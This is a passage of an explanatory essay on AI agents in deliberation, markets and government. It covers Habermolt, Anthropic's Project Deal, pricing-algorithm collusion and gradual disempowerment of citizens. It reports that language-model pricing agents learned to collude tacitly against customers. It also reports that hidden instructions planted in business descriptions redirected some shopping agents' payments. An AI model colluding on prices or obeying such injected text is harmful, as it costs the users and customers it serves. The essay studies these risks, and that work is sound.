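All these tools require people to take part themselves. Habermolt, a public website that Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built in 2026, lets an AI agent take part for them. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it has enough information to speak for the user.

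Each user's agent writes an opinion for them and can propose a consensus statement. It also ranks all the proposed statements, and the site uses the Schulze rule to pick the winner. If someone proposes a new statement later, the site places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agent that made the ranking updates it. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the site recalculates the result.

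*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140 deliberations with 159 agents. It scored how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, with 1 meaning a complete match. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes on users averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, were just as similar. Longer notes on a user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

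The obvious explanation is that an agent fills gaps in its knowledge of the user with whatever its language model tends to say about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the explanation is right, many agents could appear to agree largely because similar models wrote their opinions.

Users rarely corrected their agents. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys say in their July 2026 post *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that nobody bothers to check an agent when the outcome of the deliberation won't change anything.

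### Agreement on words, conflict over interests

The Seoul workshop in July 2026 brought together AI researchers, developers of these tools and people who work in democratic institutions. At the end, 57 participants cast 1,165 votes on 33 statements in a Polis poll. The most widely shared view was that most current AI cooperation tools will fail under real political incentives. Participants most strongly rejected the statement that people will be better off handing decisions to AI agents by 2036. The prediction that most tools will fail comes from a small, self-selected group, but it deserves some weight because many of them build or use such tools.

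The two traders from the Prisoner's Dilemma show why they may be right. Both could sincerely endorse the statement that honest trade benefits everyone, and each would still gain by keeping the goods. People in the Habermas Machine experiments gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. Five neighbours might also agree that the cost of a new road "should fall fairly" because each has a different idea of what is fair, and they would quarrel again when the first bill came.

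Agreement is easier to reach when the wording is vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement and used two language models to judge the results. Statements from Habermolt's own method represented the agents best, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily someone could act on them. Statements from a single model asked to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that designers must trade one quality against the other. However, the judges disagreed sharply about how well the specific statements represented the agents. One preferred them to a basic summary in 26% of comparisons and the other in 87%, so the trade-off may be weaker than the study suggests.

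Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record what people still disagree about, rather than express a single view, and so give later negotiations a shared starting point. Talking can also help when promises aren't binding, as it did in Ostrom's experiments. A mediator is likely to help most when people would gain from a deal but misunderstand each other. If one side would gain by breaking the deal, both sides also need something like a contract or a sanction to enforce it.

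### Who steers the mediator?

A mediator that chooses the words can also influence the outcome. In the charity experiment, AI facilitators shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points but had no effect on overall agreement. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where these shifts occurred.

AI can be highly persuasive when told to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more (likely range 3.1 to 6.1).

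A mediator has a different task, so this doesn't show that the Habermas Machine persuades anyone of its own views. In their virtual assembly, Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. That is reassuring about one system in one experiment, but it can't rule out a small bias, and an organiser with an interest in the result could train or instruct a mediator differently.

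Steering can also start before anyone drafts a statement. Low and Duys give the example of a parent whose agent asks them about a ban on social media for children under 15. The parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

Participants can catch some of this if they can see what the AI has done with their views. Team Mirai's rule that citizens must approve the summary is a simple safeguard. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the machine's predictions of their preferences so they can correct them. But a participant who talks only to the AI can't tell whether it has treated everyone else fairly.

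That problem grows with the number of people. For a meeting of 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for agreement at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could check their own table's statement and see what happened to it at each later stage. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and the original experiments had at most five people discussing a question.

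### What happens to reflection?

Citizens' assemblies are useful partly because people change their minds in them. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the Habermas Machine reduces participants to producing and rating opinions in private, and that it overvalues agreement. Volpe makes a similar argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). On Volpe's reading, Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

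In the experiments, people who used the machine did reconsider their views, since their positions moved closer together while those of people who only read each other's opinions did not. They also wrote their own arguments and criticised the draft. But they had no chance to get to know each other. Tessler and colleagues accept that a policy may later fail if the people who agreed to it don't trust one another, and consider it an open question whether a good proposal needs personal ties between them.

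The objection is much stronger against delegation, because a user of Habermolt may not know that a deliberation took place. Low and Duys acknowledge that people could lose the habit of arguing things through, and that predicting what someone would say is different from having permission to speak for them. They respond that most people are already absent from most decisions, and that they built the agents for cases where inviting everyone would cost too much.

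That defence works for a tenants' committee that would otherwise consult nobody. It is weaker if organisers use agents to replace a meeting people would have attended, which is tempting because agents are cheap. AI can also support reflection directly. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool that lets people practise finding consensus among AI characters based on real people's views. Several participants at the Seoul workshop thought AI would help assemblies more by improving how members deliberate than by simulating a larger crowd.

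### Participation without power

A well-run deliberation may change nothing if those in charge can ignore it. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) set out a scale for how much power an authority has handed over. They wrote it for decisions about AI, such as a company's rules on whether its models may persuade people, but it can also be used for other decisions.

| Level | Role of the democratic process |
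|---|---|
| 0 | None, because the authority decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice when the authority asks for it |
| 2 | Writes a full decision, which takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a certain condition arises, and makes a binding decision |
| 5 | Also controls when and how such processes take place |

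Most of the tools in this section are near the bottom of the scale. Team Mirai's proposals are at level 1 in relation to the Japanese state, because parliament can ignore them. The virtual assembly in the UK had no decision to make. The charity experiment gave people the most formal power, since the groups' choices determined where the $7,200 went.

Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend moving every decision to the top of the scale. If participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, or if the process is easy to manipulate, a binding vote commits everyone to a bad decision. Habermolt would not be ready for a binding vote. Low and Duys say that a user could send in several agents, or give one an extreme position to shift the result in their favor. Proof of personhood could help prevent users from sending in several agents, but it wouldn't stop them from exaggerating their positions.

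In delegated deliberation, users have little reason to check their agents until the results have real consequences, but an authority would be unwise to act on the results until users check their agents. One solution is to start with small decisions that have real consequences. Participants at a Cooperative AI Foundation retreat in 2025 recommended starting with low-stakes uses and trying new tools in local government. A town could let residents and their agents allocate a small part of its budget, and allow the council to veto the result only on grounds it had published beforehand. Residents would then have some reason to read what their agents had said, and a mistake would cost the town little.

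## What happens to markets when AI agents trade?

Two people can trade without agreeing about anything except the terms, but they still have to find each other, compare offers, haggle, record the deal and check that both sides keep to it. Economists call the time and money this takes transaction costs. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help explain why firms exist, since a company with its own staff doesn't have to find and bargain with a new supplier for every task.

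Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, argue that AI agents could make it far cheaper to find a trading partner and negotiate a deal. Suppose a desk is worth $30 to its owner and $50 to a stranger, so a sale would make them $20 better off in total. If finding each other and haggling takes $12 worth of time from each, the combined $24 exceeds the gain and they don't trade. If two agents do the same work for $2 each, the sale goes ahead and the pair gain $16.

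Agents could also improve the trades people already make. Some companies profit from customers' mistakes, for example by selling phone contracts that don't suit how people use their phones. An agent could compare each contract with its user's calls. It could also bargain with many sellers at once and start months early, because it costs little to run. If agents consistently sent buyers to better products, producers would have more reason to improve what they sell and less reason to spend money on persuasion.

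The argument depends on agents knowing what their users want. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and much else, and may be unable to list it all. Shahidi and colleagues also warn about agents that belong to a shop or platform, which they compare to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. These agents are convenient, but the shop or platform can use them to steer people towards particular products.

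Sellers may respond to AI agents by making their prices harder to compare. Price differences persisted after the internet made comparing prices easy, even though many economists had expected them to disappear. An agent that finds exactly the right product can also push up that product's price, because the buyer has less reason to accept a substitute.

By making it easy to apply for jobs, AI agents can also cause congestion, overwhelming employers with applications much as machine-written reports can overwhelm software maintainers. This is a social dilemma, because each job seeker gains by letting an agent send a hundred applications, whatever the others do. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that whether people will be better off overall is an empirical question.

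### Agents that take the first offer

Some of that evidence comes from a simulated market built mainly by researchers at Microsoft. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave each customer's agent a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents and paid for one of the offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

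They scored each purchase by the customer's gain,

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. V is what the customer would get from a perfect match, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. For a meal that costs $15 on average, V is $30. An agent that finds the right restaurant at $13 gains its user $17, while one that pays $11 at a place without the outdoor seating loses the whole $11.

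The agents did well when they had good information. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total when they were given the three businesses that matched best. When they had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

However, longer lists of search results made the outcomes worse. In the restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The hopeful argument depends on agents looking through everything, but most of these agents contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but its choices did not improve.

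Every model also strongly favoured the first offer. Agents accepted the first of three offers 60–100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 when it was hiring contractors, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their prices or quality. The acceptance rates alone don't measure how much money customers lose, because a customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. But this bias probably contributed to the poor results with long lists, where the first offers were more likely to come from unsuitable businesses.

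Dishonest businesses could exploit some of the agents. The researchers added fake awards and reviews, scare stories about competitors, and hidden instructions to a business's description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and hidden instructions often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose more carefully. The simulated market also had no memory. Customers in a real market could leave bad reviews and avoid a restaurant that had cheated them, but agents would need to use those reviews better than the models in the reputation games did.

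### Stronger agents get better prices

When both sides gain from a trade, they still have to divide the gain. According to *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), early studies suggest that the more capable agent tends to get the larger share.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

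The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants exchanged goods according to the results of one all-Opus run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold an owner's broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. If the owner would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid as much as $80, the sale would create a total gain of $50 at either price. The owner's share of that gain would be $8 at the lower price and $35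 at the higher one.

Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Yet people hardly noticed which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Bad products normally lose out to competitors because customers leave, but customers won't leave if they don't know the product is bad. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference to the prices it got.

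The trial has limits. The participants all worked for the company that makes both models, and nobody was trying to trick the agents. Haiku appeared only in runs whose deals were never carried out. Still, while the agents were bargaining, participants didn't know which run was real, and the price differences come from the agents' own behaviour.

If better agents win better prices, people have a reason to keep upgrading. Suppose a stronger agent costs $3 and wins its user $5 from anyone with a weaker one. A user who upgrades alone comes out $2 ahead, and one whose counterpart has already upgraded spends $3 to avoid losing $5. Both therefore upgrade, the advantage disappears, and each is $3 worse off than if neither had. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar pressure towards ever more frequent negotiation between agents. They add that some of the extra computing could go into finding terms that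 suit both sides better, in which case it would not all be wasted.

### When a good letter costs nothing

Agents that write job applications can fill up an employer's inbox, but they can do more damage by making tailored letters less informative. Employers used to learn something about applicants from the fact that they had tailored a letter to the job, even if its content was unremarkable. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action that takes effort or money can reveal a quality that nobody can see directly.

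Suppose a tailored cover letter raises a programmer's expected earnings from an application by $2. A skilled programmer understands the job at once and can write the letter in time worth $1, while a less skilled one would need time worth $3. Only the skilled programmer gains by writing one, so an employer can infer skill from a tailored letter. If AI cuts the cost to 5 cents for both, both will send tailored letters, and the employer can no longer infer skill from them. The signal works only while a letter costs skilled programmers less than the expected reward and costs everyone else more.

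In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where people hire freelancers for small jobs. They examined about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored a large share of the applications from 0 to 18 on questions such as whether the applicant had read the job description and understood the task. To estimate effort, the researchers measured how long applicants took to apply after opening the job post, which averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT came out.

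| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a better reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Each value is the cut in asking price that would improve an applicant's chances by the same amount. "Better" means higher by one standard deviation, a common measure of how spread out scores are.

Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a job application tailored it more, and this held across applications by the same person. Effort also predicted whether a freelancer would finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023, the freelancing website introduced an AI writing tool. Applications written with it had an average tailoring score of 11.88, up from 5.16 before ChatGPT, and the ones that took less time scored higher. By 2024, an application's score no longer predicted how well the job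 would go.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated it without cover letters to see who would lose. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. Workers overall were about 4% worse off, even counting the time they saved on writing, while employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires. The most able workers lost out because they tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't win jobs by asking for less.

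The simulation is an extreme case because its letters lose all their value to applicants, while real letters had lost about 42% of theirs by 2024. The simulation also leaves out any help that AI gives freelancers with the work itself.

The second row of the table suggests that employers came to rely more on track records. This favours established freelancers over newcomers, who have no record. It may not help employers much, because in the model everything they could observe apart from the letter, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

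### How pricing programs learn to collude

Sellers' programs can harm customers by cooperating with each other. Suppose two shops sell the same product. Each makes $100 a day when they compete and $180 when both charge the monopoly price. A shop that undercuts the other makes $250 a day until its rival reacts. If each responds to a price cut by returning to competition permanently, the formula for repeated play gives a minimum δ of (250 − 180)/(250 − 100), or about 0.47. Patient shops can therefore keep prices high without speaking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion.

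Software makes it easier for sellers to keep prices high because it shortens their reaction time. Compared with keeping the high price, a seller who undercuts a rival earns an extra $70 a day until the rival notices, then loses $80 a day in the price war that follows. If the rival takes a week to notice, the seller gains $490, and the price war must last more than six days to cancel that out. If a program detects the cut within an hour, the seller gains about $3, and an hour of low prices is enough.

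Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that programs can learn to do this by themselves. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program kept an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices that all the sellers had charged last time. After each round it updated the estimate for the price it had just used:

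new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round).

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. Because the formula includes future profit, a program can learn that a price cut raises profit now but lowers it by more later. The programs had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

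A profit index shows how close sellers have come to full collusion:

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If the two shops each make $156 a day, the index is (156 − 100)/(180 − 100) = 0.7, which means they have captured 70% of the extra profit that collusion could bring. A high index doesn't prove collusion, because two programs that had never learned to undercut each other would also have a high index. The price war after a forced cut is better evidence, since it shows that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

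### Would it happen in a real market?

Q-learning is slow, which is one reason to doubt that these results carry over to real markets. If two shops can each charge ten prices, there are 100 combinations of last round's prices and ten possible responses to each, so a program has 1,000 estimates to learn. A shop that changed its price once a day would need almost three years to try each response once. During that time, demand would change and new competitors might arrive. A simulation can run the same number of rounds almost immediately, and no one loses money if the prices are bad. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of the high prices also depends on timing and on what the programs can observe.

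Language models weaken the objection about speed because they don't have to learn about prices from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small, innocent-looking changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. A shop owner could therefore cause collusion without intending it.

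Collusion can also take forms that prices alone would not reveal. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided a market without communicating directly, each concentrating on different products. It also reports work from 2026 on what it calls vertical tacit collusion, in which a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. For example, a seller could learn to exploit the agents' preference for first offers by answering instantly with a high price, while the platform learned to list fast sellers first.

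Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. By 2016, researchers had found that automated repricing was widespread on Amazon's marketplace. Programs were therefore often competing with each other, but this doesn't show that they colluded. A study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues comes closer to showing collusion. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted pricing software, as one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, and they couldn't see how it worked. A program that simply matches every price cut within minutes would also discourage rivals from cutting prices, even if it had learned nothing.

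The case for concern is therefore stronger than when the only evidence came from simulations of slow-learning algorithms. It remains unknown how much more customers already pay because of AI agents.

### What the law can reach

Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, but it generally allows a shop to charge a high price in the expectation that its rivals will do the same.

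Using software to carry out a price-fixing agreement is no legal defence. In 2015 an online poster seller in the United States pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors through pricing algorithms. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, over its use of confidential data from competing landlords. The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025 that would restrict this use of data.

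Programs that learn separately to keep prices high are a harder case, since no one agreed to anything or shared any secrets. Lawmakers could ban the high prices themselves, but a court would then need to know what the competitive price would have been. Researchers can calculate that price in an experiment, but in a real market it is usually what the parties dispute. Regulators might have more success testing the program itself, for example by feeding it a rival's price cut and checking whether it responds with a price war.

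The law is also unsettled on who is responsible when an agent makes a bad deal. Shahidi and colleagues describe two approaches. One holds the person who relied on the agent responsible if they were careless, and the other holds the company that built or deployed the agent responsible even if the company was not at fault. A European Union directive of 2024 moved towards the second approach by extending product liability to software and its updates.

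### Rules for markets full of agents

Some problems have fairly simple remedies. A marketplace could hold back offers for a minute and show them all at once, so that businesses gain nothing by answering a second sooner. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to charge small fees for posts and other actions that agents can now perform in bulk. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI programs that collect their pages.

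A fee would reduce congestion in job markets, as a deposit could for software maintainers, but it would do less to make application letters informative again. Letters worked as a signal in Spence's sense because skilled people found them easier to write than others did, whereas a fee is the same for everyone. A short paid trial task might better identify skilled applicants, as long as AI couldn't do the task for them.

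Agents also make it possible to use market designs that would be too much work for people. One is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. To match workers with employers, each worker first applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. An employer can drop its provisional choice if someone better applies. When the rejections stop, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Both sides must rank their options, which is tedious when there are thousands. An agent could produce the ranking from a conversation with its user, but the ranking might be wrong in ways the user would never notice. In Anthropic's trial, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

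Shahidi and colleagues also suggest that agents could help when asking a question would reveal something about the person asking. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but worry about what the employer will conclude. If all applicants commit their agents to asking every question the law allows, asking about maternity leave reveals nothing about any of them.

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ask how permeable an economy of AI agents should be, meaning how easily events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa. They call such an economy a sandbox economy. In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another too fast for people to intervene. A similar crash among AI agents would do less harm if they traded in a separate currency that people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. A completely sealed market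 would be safe, but agents couldn't use it to buy anything their users wanted.

They expect a highly permeable economy to emerge by default. No single company controls how permeable it becomes, and each has reasons to connect its agents to ordinary markets as freely as its competitors do. Limiting these connections is therefore also a cooperation problem among the companies.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user in such an economy the same amount of agent currency and auctioning shared resources, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose two users each have 100 credits, and their agents bid for two hotel rooms. The winner of each room pays the losing bid.

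| | Beach room | City room |
|---|---|---|
| First user's bid | 70 | 30 |
| Second user's bid | 40 | 60 |

The first user gets the beach room for 40 credits and has 60 left. The second gets the city room for 30 and has 70 left. If the bids reflect what the rooms are worth to them, the first user values their own result at 70 + 60 = 130 credits and the second user's at 30 + 70 = 100. The second user also values their own result at 130 and the first user's at 100. Neither would want to swap, so the division passes Dworkin's test of fairness.

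Even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that people who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other way to take part. An auction with fixed rules allows less haggling than the market in Anthropic's trial did, but an agent that misjudges what its user wants will still bid for the wrong room. The test can't detect this if it relies on the agents' own bids.

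## Could AI weaken the hold citizens have on the state?

Markets full of AI agents need a government to enforce their rules, and people can rely on those rules only if the government has reason to serve them. Elections and courts give it some reason, and so does its dependence on citizens for work, money and cooperation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could gradually end this dependence, even if no machine tries to seize power.

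### What the state needs from its citizens

People keep governments, economies and cultures roughly in line with what they want partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems have always depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues think a state's need for its citizens may matter even more than elections, and that people overlook this need because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

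| What citizens supply | How it gives them a hold on the state | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | A state that wants a strong economy has to educate its people | AI does most of the work |
| Taxes | Collecting them depends on most people paying willingly | The state lives on taxes from AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders, and they care what happens to the people they come from | Automated weapons and surveillance replace them |
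| Consent | Rulers fear protests and uprisings | The state predicts unrest and stops it early |

This premise has historical support. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive largely because they relied on their people for resources. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic rule and became democracies about two generations later. But a government that needs its people doesn't always treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Agustina Paglayan, who traces many public school systems to rulers who wanted obedient citizens after violent conflict.

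A government's dependence on its citizens' taxes can deter its leaders from enriching themselves at the public's expense. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 80 from taxes on people's work and 20 from companies that need hardly any workers. Its leaders could keep 10 units for themselves by cutting public services, but angry citizens would then withhold a quarter of their taxes, which would cost the government 20. If citizens supplied only 20 units and the companies supplied 80, the same tax revolt would cost the government only 5, less than the 10 its leaders would gain.

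### How the dependence could end

The claim that AI could replace people on this scale is still a forecast. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work. They cite figures that put labour's share of the US economy near 60% for over a century, through every earlier wave of automation. They suggest tracking AI's own share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, which would give some warning if this pattern began to change.

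They expect competition to drive the change. A company that has a person approve every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human soldiers and planners may fear falling behind its rivals. Rulers may also prefer AI to officials who take bribes or object to orders. Some of this pressure already exists, since states compete over AI research and AI companies lobby against some regulation. But competition won't necessarily push people out of courts and armies, where a serious mistake could do more harm than a slow decision.

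The last step is that changes in the economy, politics and culture reinforce each other. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to influence laws and public attitudes. Even a sensible remedy in one area can weaken people's position in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they no longer have taxes to withhold, and the government can threaten to stop their payments. Kulveit and colleagues say people might at first stay rich while losing influence, which they call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would eventually struggle to meet basic needs. The tobacco case shows that economic power can spread into politics and culture, but the claim that disempowerment would become irreversible is a forecast.

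In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and act on it, so the expectation of powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but think companies would use their growing wealth to overcome it.

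History offers some support to both sides. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes how democracies responded to the mass movements of the industrial age with social security and collective bargaining. It also cites research suggesting that factory employment makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Workers won those reforms when employers and armies needed people. If AI replaces people, resistance is more likely to succeed early, while they still have this leverage.

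### What oil states can and cannot show

The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens who pay no taxes participate less in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Economists use the broader term "resource curse" for the way natural wealth often seems to leave countries with poorer growth or worse government.

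Some countries with strong institutions have earned large revenues from natural resources without citizens losing their hold on the state. Norway was already an established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969. It now saves much of the state's oil income in a public fund, and its citizens still pay high taxes. Botswana has a long tradition of public assemblies and has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, a year before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit. One party governed for 58 years but gave up power when it lost the 2024 election. By contrast, Venezuela slid into authoritarian rule after four decades of elected governments. But its oil wealth came before its democracy, so it doesn't clearly test whether strong institutions protect a country that later finds oil.

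These cases suggest that a new source of revenue need not ruin institutions that already work, which is good news for the established democracies where much AI wealth is likely to arise. But a handful of countries can't establish a rule. Oil gave the Norwegian state another source of money, but Norway still needs its people to run its hospitals, businesses and army. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which the state no longer needs workers or soldiers either. No country has been through that, so these cases support only the part of the argument about taxes.

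### Ownership and votes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply written as rough notes, points out that the end of wages would not end human income. If AI does all the work, the profits go to the companies' owners, who are people, and AI can invest the money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. The leaders of powerful states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers, if developers had made AI reliably do what its users want. These leaders could therefore see their own loss of power coming, and they are few enough to coordinate against it. The reply considers it about ten times less likely that everybody loses power despite reliable AI than that a few people gain nearly all of it or that unreliable AI causes a catastrophe.

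That is a reasonable defence of the claim that some people will stay in control, but it offers most citizens little comfort. Even according to the reply, only a small fraction of people will own much capital, and states may lose their reason to look after everyone else.

Spreading share ownership widely would help, because the state would again depend on ordinary people for revenue. But it would not fully replace the leverage people get from working. Workers can strike, and if they lose their savings they can earn more. Shareholders who don't work rely on the state to protect their shares, and may have nothing to fall back on if the state seizes those shares. Ownership would therefore have to be spread while courts still reliably enforced property rights.

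Voting gives citizens a hold on the state that doesn't depend on their economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. But in these democracies, human officials run the elections and human soldiers might refuse to help a government cancel one. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

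Formal power can remain after real influence is gone. British laws still need the monarch's assent, but the monarch no longer decides what they say. That change took a civil war and a revolution as well as gradual reform, so it is weak evidence that voters could lose power without noticing. Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would do great harm.

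### Can institutions decay from within?

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, make a separate argument that doesn't require AI to replace most workers. They are concerned with civic institutions such as the courts, universities and the free press. These institutions depend on people who learn a role, follow its rules and answer to one another, and Hartzog and Silbey think AI damages them in three ways:

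- **It erodes expertise.** Junior staff learn by doing difficult work under experienced colleagues. If AI does that work, a tax office may eventually have nobody who can tell when the AI is wrong.
- **It short-circuits decisions.** A slow procedure gives people a chance to reflect, object or refuse. Automation can remove these steps, along with the reasons that make a decision legitimate.
- **It isolates people.** Those who get used to a personalised assistant may lose patience with colleagues and fellow citizens who disagree with them.

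In Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They believe the harm mostly comes from AI working as intended, so preventing misuse would not be enough.

The law school dean Andrew Perlman replied that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, while many people deal with much worse ones. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, adds that public trust in institutions had been falling for years before these systems appeared. He thinks AI may speed up the decline. In his reading, Perlman wants ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while Hartzog and Silbey regard the possible loss as so large and permanent that it calls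 for precaution.

Each of the three effects is plausible, and researchers could test them separately, for example by checking whether trainees who use AI become worse at spotting its errors. There is already some evidence of isolation from the three-week chatbot trial described earlier, in which users of a flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact. This small effect doesn't show that universities or courts will collapse. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper but says its argument applies to current approaches to AI, not every possible kind. Institutions can also decide where to use AI. A court might use it to search past cases but still require a judge to write the reasons for each ruling.

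### Who bears the risk of relying on AI?

People inside an institution are more likely to check an AI system's work if they pay for its mistakes. Codreanu (2026), in *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, argues that people can't rely on AI in a stable way unless institutions share out the risk that remains after every precaution. At present this risk falls almost entirely on the people and organisations that use AI, because a machine can't be fined or lose its licence. Relying on AI is justified only if

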